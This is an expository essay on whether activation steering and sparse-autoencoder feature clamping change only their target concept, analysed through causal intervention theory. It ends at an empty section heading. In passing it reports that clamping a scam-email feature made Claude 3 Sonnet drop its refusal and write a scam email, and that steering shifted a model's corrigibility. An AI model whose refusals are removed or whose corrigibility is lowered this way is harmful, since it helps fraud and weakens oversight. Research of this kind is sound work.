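# Whether activation steering changes only the concept it targets

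## How steering and feature clamping work

Activation steering is a family of techniques for changing a language model's behaviour by altering its internal state while it runs, without changing its trained weights. Partway through the computation, the user either adds a vector that represents a concept, such as flattery or weddings, or fixes the strength of one learned unit that represents it. Most uses of the technique depend on whether this changes only the targeted concept.

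An intervention that makes a model less biased may not be worth using if it also makes the model worse at recalling facts. Selectivity also matters, less obviously, to someone who wants to understand a model. If raising the unit labelled "coffee" turns the output towards coffee, they infer that the unit represents coffee, but that inference is weaker if the intervention changed several things at once. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used steering both as a safety tool and as a check on its own interpretations, and so relies on it heavily. A tester who suppresses a concept to see how the model behaves without it also needs to know that the intervention removed nothing else.

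Early work treated selectivity as a design goal. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) lists "no side effects on unsteered parts of the model" among the properties a steering method should have. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) instead starts from the premise that steering is "never perfectly targeted". How much these positions differ depends on what the user adds and what they add it to.

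### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Every token enters the model as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. GPT-2-XL, which Turner and colleagues used in most of their experiments, has 48 layers, and each of its activations has 1,600 numbers. One can picture it as an arrow from the origin in 1,600-dimensional space.

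Each layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a direct path from input to output that successive blocks read from and write to. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

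Most steering methods edit the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. The stream's structure affects how selective steering can be, because all layers share it and no concept has a separate channel. A vector added at layer 13 stays in the sum that later layers read unless one of them cancels it by adding its opposite. Each layer's attention component also moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an edit at one token can affect how the model processes every token after it.

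### Steering vectors

The simplest method uses one pair of prompts. Turner and colleagues ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, recorded the activations at a chosen layer and subtracted the second from the first. They multiplied the difference by a number, the injection coefficient, and added the result to the activations of a new prompt. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model called the reader disgusting, while the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

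A more systematic test used a vector made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for the word "weddings". With this vector added at the most effective layer, over 90% of the completions of an unrelated sentence contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without it. Another test measured how well the model predicted 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. Adding the vector improved prediction on the wedding documents, while prediction on the rest stayed about the same. This is coarse evidence for selectivity, because the average over unrelated documents can stay level while some predictions improve and others get worse.

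A single pair is a noisy basis for a vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds. Each of their pairs consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers appended, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. They recorded the activation at the answer letter in both cases. If a⁺ and a⁻ are the two activations and there are N pairs, the steering vector is

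v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻),

which equals the mean of the first group minus the mean of the second. Hence the usual name, difference of means. To steer, the user replaces the activation h at the chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv.

The steering coefficient α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. Panickssery and colleagues apply the update at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, their vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or change) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at α = 1, and lowered it to 0.45 at α = −1. Larger coefficients made the model's free-form text worse, so they limited the range they used.

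A made-up example in three dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose two polite answers give the activations (3, 1, 2) and (5, 1, 0), with mean (4, 1, 1), and two rude answers give (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 1), with mean (2, 0, 1). Subtracting the rude mean from the polite mean gives the steering vector for politeness, v = (2, 1, 0). If the model computes h = (1, 2, 3) at a token in a new text, steering with α = 1.5 changes h to (4, 3.5, 3), and steering with α = −1 changes it to (−1, 1, 3).

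The vector contains whatever differed, on average, between the two groups. If the polite answers happened to be longer, and the second coordinate tracks length, then adding v makes the answers longer as well as more polite. Panickssery and colleagues guard against this by holding the question constant within each pair, which should cancel most confounding variables but cannot cancel any that always accompany the behaviour. *VIAS* (2026), which builds one such vector for each of several values that a model should respect, notes that different values can produce similar vectors.

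For a given α, steering adds the same vector αv at every token, whatever the model was computing there. The effect on the output varies because it depends on the activation αv is added to and on how the remaining layers process the sum (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation as approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each property of the input, with each weight determined by how strongly that property is present. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, emotion and sentiment as concepts that researchers suppose have this kind of simple structure. The hypothesis has been useful for steering,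 but Jørgensen and Hansen call it somewhat contested, and success with one vector is little evidence that every concept corresponds to a direction.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A feature here is a direction or learned unit inside the model that researchers take to stand for a concept. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

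Shi and colleagues give a small example with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along its own direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½. A decoder that sets negative readings to zero then recovers the feature strengths exactly. When all three features are active at equal strength, their contributions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are active together. Steering one feature also shifts the readings of any feature whose direction overlaps with its own, which is called interference.

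A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this packing. Researchers train it on the activations of a finished model. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds one direction dⱼ for each feature and rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + Σ aⱼdⱼ,

where b is a constant vector. Training penalises two things, the gap between x and x̂ and the total strength of the features in use. The second penalty makes the description sparse.

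In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features for the residual stream at the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The error term, e = x − x̂, is the part of the model's activations that no feature describes. They also thought a complete dictionary would probably need orders of magnitude more features.

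The features have no labels at first, so people or a second language model write a label for each one after looking at the texts on which it is most active. These labels may be wrong. But one training run yields millions of candidate directions, including some that nobody would have thought to build a contrast set for. Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with difference vectors on seven concepts for which feature steering had worked. Difference vectors worked about as well for two of them and failed to steer usefully for the other five. However, the researchers built these vectors from only one or two examples of each kind, and they warn that difference vectors may match or outperform feature steering with more data.

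### Clamping

Clamping a feature means fixing its strength at a chosen value c during the forward pass, the model's run from input to prediction. At every token, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error term. They set the chosen feature's strength to c and leave the others unchanged. They then rebuild the activation from these strengths, add back the unchanged error term, and run the later layers on the result.

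A short calculation shows what this amounts to. Before the edit,

x = b + Σ aⱼdⱼ + e.

Afterwards every term is the same except that of feature i, where cdᵢ has taken the place of aᵢdᵢ. Subtracting the first activation from the second leaves

x′ − x = (c − aᵢ)dᵢ.

Clamping a feature to a value c therefore also adds a multiple of a fixed direction, but the coefficient depends on the input. If the feature was inactive, the coefficient is c. If the text had already activated the feature at close to c, the coefficient is close to zero, and if the activation was above c, the coefficient is negative and clamping reduces the activation to c.

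A two-dimensional example has feature directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, with strengths 2 and 5, and with b and e equal to zero. Clamping the second feature at 10 changes the activation from (5, 4) to (8, 8). The difference, (3, 4), is 5 times d₂, which matches the formula. The autoencoder's entry for the first feature is still 2, but the activation's projection onto d₁ rises from 5 to 8 because the two directions are not perpendicular.

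"Clamp" does not always have this meaning. Ronge and colleagues, who repeated parts of Anthropic's work on the open model Llama 3.1, use it for multiplying the feature's current output by 1 + k, where k is a coefficient, so a feature at zero stays at zero. They also describe Anthropic's procedure as an increase by some multiple of the original value. Templeton and colleagues, however, state their values in the Anthropic paper as multiples of the feature's maximum over the training data, and stress that they intervened where the feature was inactive. *Look Before You Steer* adds a scaled copy of the decoder direction, which is ordinary vector steering with dᵢ in place of v. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026), a paper about neural networks that stand in for fluid-dynamics simulations, distinguishes the operations as "scale", "additive" and "clamp".

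The values below show how the pushes along dᵢ differ with a coefficient of 10 for adding, a target of 10 for clamping, and k = 2 for multiplying.

| Operation | Push along dᵢ | Feature at 0 | Feature at 4 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding (α = 10) | α | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Clamping (c = 10) | c − aᵢ | 10 | 6 | −2 |
| Multiplying (k = 2) | k·aᵢ | 0 | 8 | 24 |

Two papers that both report "clamping at 10" may therefore describe different interventions on the same model, and even opposite ones on tokens where the feature is already strongly active.

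### An early demonstration

A well-known example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in March 2024 and since superseded. One of its features was active on text about transit infrastructure, such as trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. When asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk". When Templeton and colleagues clamped the feature to five times its maximum, the model answered "Walk across the bridge", though the question hadn't mentioned a bridge. The effect fits the feature's label, which is more impressive because the label was based only on texts where the feature was active. But this is one chosen example, and a four-word answer can't show how the clamp would have affected the model's arithmetic or politeness.

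A factor of five puts the feature outside the range it showed on the training data, which Templeton and colleagues found was typically necessary for interesting results. They suspect that features with related meanings normally rise together, so a feature raised alone has to rise further to have the same effect. If so, a successful clamp tends to put the model into a state that ordinary text does not produce. With the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, clamping typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

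Claude 3 Sonnet refused to write an email requesting money and called the request unethical. When a feature for scam emails was clamped to ten times its maximum activation, the model wrote the email, asking for $1,000,000. The clamp changed the subject matter and removed the refusal. The output doesn't show whether the refusal disappeared because the concept of a scam email had grown stronger or because the clamp affected whatever governs refusal by another route.

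## The standard: ideal and fat-handed interventions

If someone changes one thing and an outcome follows, the outcome may be due to that change or to something else they disturbed. Theories of causation use the idea of an intervention to separate these possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change in a cause, one that can alter the outcome only through that cause. An ideal intervention fits this description. A fat-handed intervention changes the targeted cause but also directly changes other causes of the outcome.

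### Pearl's surgery

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the idea a mathematical form. In Pearl's models every variable has an equation,

Xᵢ = Fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where Paᵢ stands for the direct causes of Xᵢ that the model includes and Uᵢ sums up the influence of everything it leaves out. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, which one could disrupt without disturbing the others. To intervene on Xᵢ, one deletes its equation, writes Xᵢ = xᵢ in its place, and uses the new value wherever Xᵢ occurs in the remaining equations. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this erases every arrow that points into Xᵢ and keeps the rest.

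A barometer makes a simple example. Low air pressure Z causes storms Y and also lowers the barometer's reading X, so low readings and storms go together. Suppose that

X = Z + U, and Y = 1 (a storm) if Z is below 1,000 hectopascals, otherwise 0.

Suppose someone pushes a barometer's needle to 980 on a day when the pressure is 1,020. The equation for the reading, X, becomes X = 980. The equation for a storm, Y, still depends on the pressure, Z, which is still 1,020, so there is no storm. Someone who only observes a reading of 980 should expect a storm, because the reading is evidence of low pressure. Pearl uses a "do" operator to distinguish setting X from observing it. P(Y | X = 980) differs from P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = 980)) equals P(Y).

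The size of an effect is the difference in Y between two interventions that set X to different values. If Y = aX + U, changing X from x′ to x by intervention changes Y by a(x − x′), whatever the value of U. In more complex systems, the difference depends on background conditions. In Eberhardt's *Direct Cause*, for example, a full petrol tank affects whether a car starts only if the battery has charge.

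By stipulation, Pearl's surgery changes only the equation it targets. This leaves open whether any actual procedure could do the same, so judging a real procedure requires conditions that it might fail.

### Four conditions on a real intervention

Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, proposed conditions of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as M1 to M4. They treat the intervention as a variable I with its own causes and effects, and define it for a target X with respect to an outcome Y.

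- M1: I is the only cause of X, so X no longer depends on whatever used to determine it. In a study of wine and heart disease, doctors who merely advise some people to drink wine break this condition, because income and habit still influence how much each person drinks.
- M2: I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X. The placebo effect breaks this condition. A doctor gives patients a drug that does nothing, and they recover faster because they expect to. Giving the drug helped them, but the drug itself did not.
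- M3: No cause of I affects Y by a route that avoids X. An experimenter breaks this condition by checking the air pressure before setting the barometer, and setting it low on low-pressure days. Storms then follow low settings, although the needle has no influence on the weather.
- M4: I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they had, except for those on the path from I through X to Y. A doctor who stops a patient's usual medicine when starting a new one breaks this condition.

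The doctor in the last example also breaks M2, since stopping the old medicine gives the intervention a second route to the patient's health. Woodward's 2003 book words the fourth condition slightly differently, so that it covers more. I must be statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X. Baumgartner and Gebharter's *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* reproduces this version. It also excludes coincidental association, where the intervention and the other cause vary together although neither influences the other and they have no common cause. Random assignment gives independence in the population, but in a trial of twenty patients, coin tosses may still put most of the younger ones in the treated group.

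Because the definition refers to a particular outcome, Y, a procedure can be ideal for one outcome and fat-handed for another. Giving patients a drug they know they are taking is a poor way to learn whether it relieves pain, since their hopes affect their pain, but it may be a good way to learn how much of the drug reaches the blood. Evidence that a procedure is ideal for one outcome therefore gives little assurance that it is ideal for another.

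An experimenter can check these conditions without already knowing whether X affects Y, because they concern the causes of I and the routes from I to Y. The experimenter can therefore still learn something from the result, so the test isn't circular even though the conditions use the word "cause" throughout. The encyclopedia entry does acknowledge that they cannot reduce causation to anything simpler.

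### Replacing a cause or adding to it

M1 is the most demanding condition, and many useful experiments violate it. In *Interventions and Causal Inference*, Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish two ways of intervening on a variable, according to what happens to its usual causes.

A structural intervention replaces them. In a drug trial, a coin decides who receives the drug, so the patient's age, which might otherwise influence the doctor's choice, no longer does. If T is treatment, A is age and H is the health outcome, the probabilities before the intervention are

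P(T, A, H) = P(A) · P(T | A) · P(H | A, T).

The intervention replaces P(T | A) with P(T | I) and leaves the other two terms unchanged. Any remaining association between treatment and health therefore cannot come from age.

A parametric intervention shifts the variable and leaves its usual causes in effect. Eberhardt and Scheines's example is adding $10,000 a year to people's incomes. Someone who earned $30,000 now has $40,000, and someone who earned $80,000 has $90,000. The $50,000 gap between them remains, and education and family background still influence income. A structural intervention might instead give both of them $50,000. In the formula for income C and socio-economic status S, the parametric intervention changes the term P(C | S) to P(C | S, I), which still contains S.

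Adding money doesn't break the link between people's background and their income, so if richer people in the study are healthier, their background may still be the reason. The experimenter can avoid this problem by flipping a coin to decide who receives the money, then comparing the people who received it with those who did not. That comparison isolates the effect of the extra $10,000, though we learn little from it about what would happen if everyone had the same income.

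Parametric interventions also have advantages. Assigning incomes at random would be very expensive, and unethical if it left some participants with too little to live on. Parametric interventions can also reveal more of the causal structure because they leave it intact. Eberhardt and Scheines prove that a single experiment can uncover the causal relations among any number of variables if the experimenter nudges several of them independently at once. With structural interventions on several variables at once, the corresponding bound for N variables is log₂(N) + 1 experiments, or four for eight variables. Both results assume that every common cause is measured, and the single experiment needs more data. Eberhardt also constructs a case in which a parametric intervention that moves one conditional probability from 0.8 to 0.85 can detect a direct causal link that no structural intervention on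 the observed variables can detect.

Structural and parametric interventions differ in whether they replace the target's causes, but by definition both act directly only on the target. Real procedures that resemble either kind can also act directly on other variables.

| | Acts on the target alone | Also acts on another cause of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the target's usual causes | A coin assigns drug or placebo, and nobody knows who has which | A coin assigns drug or nothing, and the patients know |
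| Adds to the target's usual causes | Participants receive $10,000 | Participants receive $10,000 and free medical care |

Eberhardt notes that Woodward's definition permits only structural interventions, so the $10,000 intervention fails it even when nothing else goes wrong. The definition is too strict for judging side effects, where the question is whether the outcome changed only through the target. A parametric intervention that satisfies M2 to M4 meets this requirement.

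### What a fat hand does to the result

In a footnote, Eberhardt and Scheines describe "fat-hand" interventions as ones that imply correlated interventions on two variables. They set these interventions aside because causal discovery methods would need to be adapted to handle them and the paper's theorems would not hold in general. The guarantees about what experiments can reveal therefore assume that the experimenter can change one variable at a time.

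A short calculation shows the damage. Suppose the outcome depends on the target X and on another cause Z, with Y = aX + cZ. An intervention raises X by δ and, by a separate route, raises Z by ε. The outcome then changes by

ΔY = aδ + cε.

An experimenter who attributes the whole change to X will estimate its effect per unit as a + cε/δ instead of a. In the placebo case a is zero, so the entire estimate comes from the second term. If a and c have opposite signs, the two terms may cancel, and X will appear to have no effect when it has one. Making the intervention stronger doesn't reduce the error when ε grows in proportion to δ, because the ratio ε/δ stays the same.

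Definitions of "fat-handed" differ on which side effects count. Baumgartner and Gebharter use Scheines's 2005 definition, which calls an intervention fat-handed if it influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* quotes Woodward's 2008 definition, under which a fat-handed intervention affects variables that are off the route through X and that themselves affect Y. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure, which protects both the heart and the kidneys, and both benefits improve the chance of survival. The drug is fat-handed on a literal reading of Scheines's wording, because two paths lead from it to survival, but not under Woodward's definition, because both paths run through blood pressure. Woodward's definition is the better standard for side effects, because effects that branch after the target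 are still effects of the target.

### Targets with more than one way to change

An intervention can also be hard to interpret when it affects the outcome only through its target. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described "ambiguous manipulations", using total cholesterol as an example. Total cholesterol combines high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against heart disease, with low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes it. A given total may consist of a little HDL and a lot of LDL, or a medium amount of each.

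Suppose, with invented numbers, that total cholesterol is simply HDL + LDL and that a heart disease risk score equals 3 × LDL − 2 × HDL. A patient has 50 units of HDL and 130 of LDL, so the total is 180. If the total rises to 200 and all 20 extra units are LDL, the score rises by 60. If they are all HDL, the score falls by 40. If 8 are LDL and 12 are HDL, the score does not change. In Pearl's notation, do(total = 200) has no definite effect on the risk score until we specify how the total reaches 200.

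*Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the ambiguity in this case would remain even without confounding or random error. Better experimental technique cannot remove it, because it comes from choosing total cholesterol as the cause. The doctor can either specify the manipulation ("raise the total by raising LDL") or replace the total with its two components. A study might still find a stable average effect of total cholesterol if most rises in a population happen in the same way, but that average would describe the usual mix and could mislead anyone who raised the total by another method.

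This differs from the placebo effect because total cholesterol consists of HDL and LDL, whereas a patient's expectations are not part of the drug. If raising total cholesterol by raising LDL counts as fat-handed because it also changes LDL, then every intervention on total cholesterol is fat-handed.

### Wholes and parts

A debate in the philosophy of biology depends on this point. Biologists often explain what an organism does by what its parts do. Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that they identify the relevant parts by experiment. Roughly, a part belongs to the mechanism if intervening on the part changes the whole and intervening on the whole changes the part.

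Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that the second kind of experiment cannot be an ideal intervention. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and the tissue collapses. The folding consists of these events, so it cannot change unless at least one of them changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. But the folding does not cause the release of potassium, because a cause must be distinct from its effect and the release is part of the folding. A touch that changes both must therefore reach them along two different paths, which violates the requirement that every path from the intervention to the outcome go through the target. The same argument applies to any whole and the parts it supervenes on.

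In *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, Romero (2015) also explains the relation between levels by fat-handed interventions, not by causation between a whole and its parts. According to Krickel, Romero holds that interventions on the whole and on its components are both fat-handed, while Baumgartner and Gebharter require this only of interventions on the whole, since a part can change while the whole stays the same.

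Woodward responded to problems of this type in 2011 by exempting paths that avoid X but go through something on which X supervenes. Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this exemption, taken alone, makes parts and wholes count as causes of each other. They therefore also require that it be possible to change a cause strictly before its effect changes. They also use fat-handedness as evidence. If every cause of the folding that anyone finds also affects the cells, the best explanation is that the cells' activity constitutes the folding. If the two were only effects of a shared cause, someone should eventually find a way to change one without the other.

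Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters never intervene on a whole in the way the argument supposes. For example, a roundworm backs away when biologists tap it on the head. The tap acts on the input of a process, the retreat is the output, and the activity of a particular neuron comes in between. Experimenters can tap the worm and record the neuron, silence the neuron and see whether a tap still makes the worm retreat, or stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm retreats without a tap. Each is an ordinary intervention on one stage of a process with respect to another. Craver and colleagues add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments. Otherwise, one could wrongly conclude that brushing the worm's head kills the neuron, because brushing makes it fire faster and extreme stimulation can kill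 it.

They also distinguish two kinds of fat-handedness. The kind that causes trouble is de facto fat-handedness, where one intervention changes two variables that could each have produced the effect independently. Fat-handedness is metaphysically necessary when changing one variable necessarily changes the other, as with a whole and its parts, so the two are not competing as independent causes of the effect.

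In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) find the new account of the experiments unsatisfactory. Tapping the worm changes the input, but the phenomenon is the relation between input and output, and changing that would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. On their reading, the account turns constitution into ordinary causation, which Craver had set out to avoid. They also construct a system that passes all the tests although no influence ever travels from the input to the output through the component. The input affects the component only under some background conditions, and the component affects the output only under others, so experiments can detect each link under the right conditions even though the two are never active at the same time.

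Instead of using the tests, Baumgartner and Casini define constituents by a coupling that no experiment can break. Every cause of the whole must also cause at least one member of a minimal set of its parts, no matter how many more causes researchers add to the analysis. Woodward objected in 2022 to calling such a cause a "common cause", arguing that one should be able to fix the two effects of a common cause independently. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the label doesn't matter, and that "two-path cause" would do as well.

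Their counterexample is a serious problem for the proposed tests, but it does not undermine the distinction between de facto and necessary fat-handedness. Their own theory needs a similar distinction, since it separates couplings that an experimenter could break from those that nobody could. Both sides accept that changing a whole changes some of its parts, and they disagree largely about how to describe this. Craver and colleagues' distinction is the one to use for judging an intervention. If a patient's LDL rises and total cholesterol rises with it, the rise in LDL is a more exact description of the same event, not a competing explanation of what follows.

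### Changing one mental state

Psychology is a harder case because beliefs, moods and intentions depend on each other in ways nobody can fully list. Eberhardt and Scheines report John Campbell's 2006 argument that a structural intervention on a mental state is impossible. One can make a person believe something, but the belief will still depend on that person's earlier beliefs and experiences. If it did not, it would be questionable whether the same person still held it.

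Campbell's argument concerns M1 and implies that interventions on minds are parametric, like the $10,000. A parametric intervention can still act on its target alone. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, goes further, arguing that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft (that is, parametric) and fat-handed. Eronen adds that no conceptual tools currently exist for drawing causal conclusions from interventions with both defects. Researchers can realistically hold other influences constant only across groups, and findings about groups do not justify conclusions about any one individual.

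Suppose a friend persuades someone that a bridge is unsafe. The person now avoids the bridge, feels anxious and trusts the city's engineers less. Some of these changes presumably follow from the new belief. But the friend may have sounded frightened, and the tone alone could have caused the anxiety. To tell how much the conversation affected the person other than through the new belief, a psychologist would have to measure the person's other mental states well enough to detect changes and have some way to find out what caused them.

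Eronen's conclusion is about what is likely, so some interventions on minds can still be better than others. A written note in neutral language would probably produce the belief about the bridge with less added fear than a trembling voice would. The size of that difference would have to be measured, and it may vary from person to person.

### Three kinds of accompanying change

When an intervention changes something besides its target, the second change can be related to the target in any of three ways. A drug meant to lower a patient's mean blood pressure can illustrate all three. Doctors estimate mean blood pressure from the peak pressure at each heartbeat and the lowest pressure between beats.

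The drug also lowers the peak pressure. That drop is all or part of the drop in mean pressure, the drug's target, because the mean cannot fall unless the peak or the low point does. It is therefore no reason to call the drug imprecise.

The patient also feels dizzy on standing up because the pressure is now low. This effect is mediated by the target, even if it is unwelcome enough that the doctor may stop the treatment. The drug only lowered blood pressure, and any other method that lowered it as much in the same patient should cause the same dizziness.

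Finally, the patient develops a dry cough. ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drugs, cause a cough through a chemical pathway that doesn't depend on the fall in pressure. Because this effect bypasses the target, the drug violates M2 with respect to coughing. This is the only one of the three changes that violates the standard.

An experimenter can separate the dizziness from the cough by holding the target constant. If doctors gave the drug but kept the pressure from changing by other means, the dizziness should disappear while the cough remained. A placebo group applies the same reasoning to a drug trial. Its patients go through the whole procedure without receiving the drug, so any improvement they share with the treated group did not come from the drug.

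We need another test for constitution, which is whether the target could have changed on this occasion if the second thing had stayed the same. If it could not, that doesn't quite establish constitution, because the second thing might be an earlier cause of the change. For example, the patient's blood pressure could not have fallen if the drug had never entered the bloodstream, but the drug's entry caused the fall and is not part of it. This is why Baumgartner and Casini require a constituent to be part of the whole as well as inseparable from it.

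The classification shows which side effects a better drug might avoid. A better drug might lower blood pressure without causing a cough, but no drug can avoid the dizziness that low pressure itself causes, except by lowering the pressure less. The classification depends on how precisely the doctor has named the target. If the aim was to lower only the peak pressure, a drop in the minimum pressure is not part of the intended change, and the doctor has to find out what caused it. Someone who names the target only after seeing the results can describe almost any unwelcome change as part of it.

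The same questions apply when someone adds a steering vector to a language model or clamps one of its features, and M1 to M4 let us ask them one at a time.

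## How far steering and clamping fall short of the ideal

One can describe a steering edit as replacing a list of numbers, changing the strength of a feature, or making a concept more or less prominent in what the model writes. An intervention is ideal only with respect to a particular target, so whether the edit is ideal depends on whether the target is the numbers, the feature, or the concept.

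### The activation and the concept

If the target is the activation itself, replacing the activation at layer 20 with another vector satisfies M1 to M4, as long as the user doesn't choose the new vector based on something else that affects the output. The user knows exactly what the later layers will receive, and the text no longer determines that vector. The weights, the earlier layers and the other tokens' activations at that layer stay the same, so the replacement affects the output only through the vector.

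Few sciences allow experiments as controlled as those on neural networks. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) contrast these networks with weather, brains and economies, noting that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy". Researchers can also run a model twice on the same prompt, once with the edit and once without, whereas a psychologist can't return a person to the state they were in before a conversation.

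Describing the edit as an intervention on a concept is open to doubt. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as their example. If replacing the activations at some layer makes a model refuse more often, this is evidence that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal, or that the edit would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt written to get round a model's refusals).

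In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, Williams (2024) uses a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The lines on a map are a vehicle, and the territory they represent is their content. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a unit or a direction, and the content might be dog heads or fur. Researchers often use "feature" for both. Williams points out that a 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which fits vehicles inside the network, but also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs.

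*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) distinguishes the vehicles of representation, which interact causally with each other and eventually produce the output, from their contents, which are the external conditions that make sense of those interactions. Only vehicles take part in the computation, so intervening on a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge means changing whatever represents it in the model. An exact edit of a vector can fail to do this because the vector may represent something else, or only part of what the user had in mind. Even if the vector is the right vehicle, it may overlap with others, so that changing it changes them too.

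Replacing a model's internal vectors precisely can still produce only an approximation of the intended meaning, as an experiment by Li and colleagues (2021) shows. They used models trained further on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. They took a model's internal vectors for a text in which someone drains the first beaker, then replaced the vectors for the second beaker's description with those from a text in which someone drains the second beaker. The combined vectors, which no text had produced, should represent two empty beakers. After the edit, the model's next instructions were consistent with two empty beakers more often than before, but not always. Millière and Buckner conclude in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that the edit induced an approximate rather than a perfect representation.

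### Three edits and four conditions

Here the target is the strength of one feature at the edited layer, and the outcome is some behaviour of the model. If the feature's direction is the unit vector w, its reading is the dot product w·h, which measures how far the activation h extends along w. A sparse autoencoder also assigns each feature a strength, which may differ from this reading.

The table compares vector addition and clamping with ablation, which removes a feature. One way to ablate a feature is to clamp its stored strength at zero. The version in the table instead removes the activation's entire component along the feature's direction w, by replacing h with h − (w·h)w.

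| Condition | Adding a vector | Clamping a feature | Removing a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: the intervention alone determines the target | Fails, because the text still affects the feature's strength | Holds for the stored strength but not for the reading | Holds for the reading, which is zero for every text |
| M2: no route to the outcome avoids the target | Fails if the vector overlaps with other features that affect the outcome | Fails in the same case | Fails in the same case |
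| M3: no cause of the intervention affects the outcome by another route | Holds if the user fixes the vector and coefficient in advance | Holds if the user fixes the value in advance | Holds if the user applies it to every text |
| M4: the other causes of the outcome keep their values | Fails for the readings of overlapping features | Fails for those readings, although the stored strengths stay the same | Fails for the readings of overlapping features |

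Vector addition is a parametric intervention, like giving everyone $10,000, because the feature's strength still differs between texts as much as before. Geiger and colleagues similarly distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from a broader class in which the new mechanism may depend on the old one. They relate the two to Eberhardt and Scheines's structural and parametric interventions.

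Clamping fixes a feature's stored strength regardless of the text, but the feature's reading still depends on the text. In the earlier example with feature directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), clamping the second feature at 10 gave the activation (8, 8). The reading for the second feature is then 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 8 = 11.2. The extra 1.2 comes from the first feature, which has strength 2. On a text where the first feature has strength 4, the same clamp gives a reading of 12.4.

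Even an edit that satisfies M1 does so only at the layer where the user applies it. Later layers may compute the concept again from features the edit didn't change, so clamping one feature at layer 20 doesn't hold the model's other representations of the concept constant.

M3 is easy to satisfy but also easy to violate by accident. Suppose a company steers a model towards caution only when a filter flags the prompt as dangerous, and then compares the steered answers with the unsteered ones. The flagged prompts would probably have received more cautious answers even without steering. Running every prompt with and without steering solves this. Clamping needs extra care because its push depends on how active the feature already was, so its unintended effects will often be largest on texts where the feature was inactive.

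M2 and M4 both fail because a change along one direction alters the reading of every feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to it, which gives the edit a second route to the output. The second route matters only for outcomes that depend on those other features. A vector that overlaps with a feature for French text might be an ideal intervention for studying a model's arithmetic but a fat-handed one for studying which language it writes in.

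### Neurons, directions and whole components

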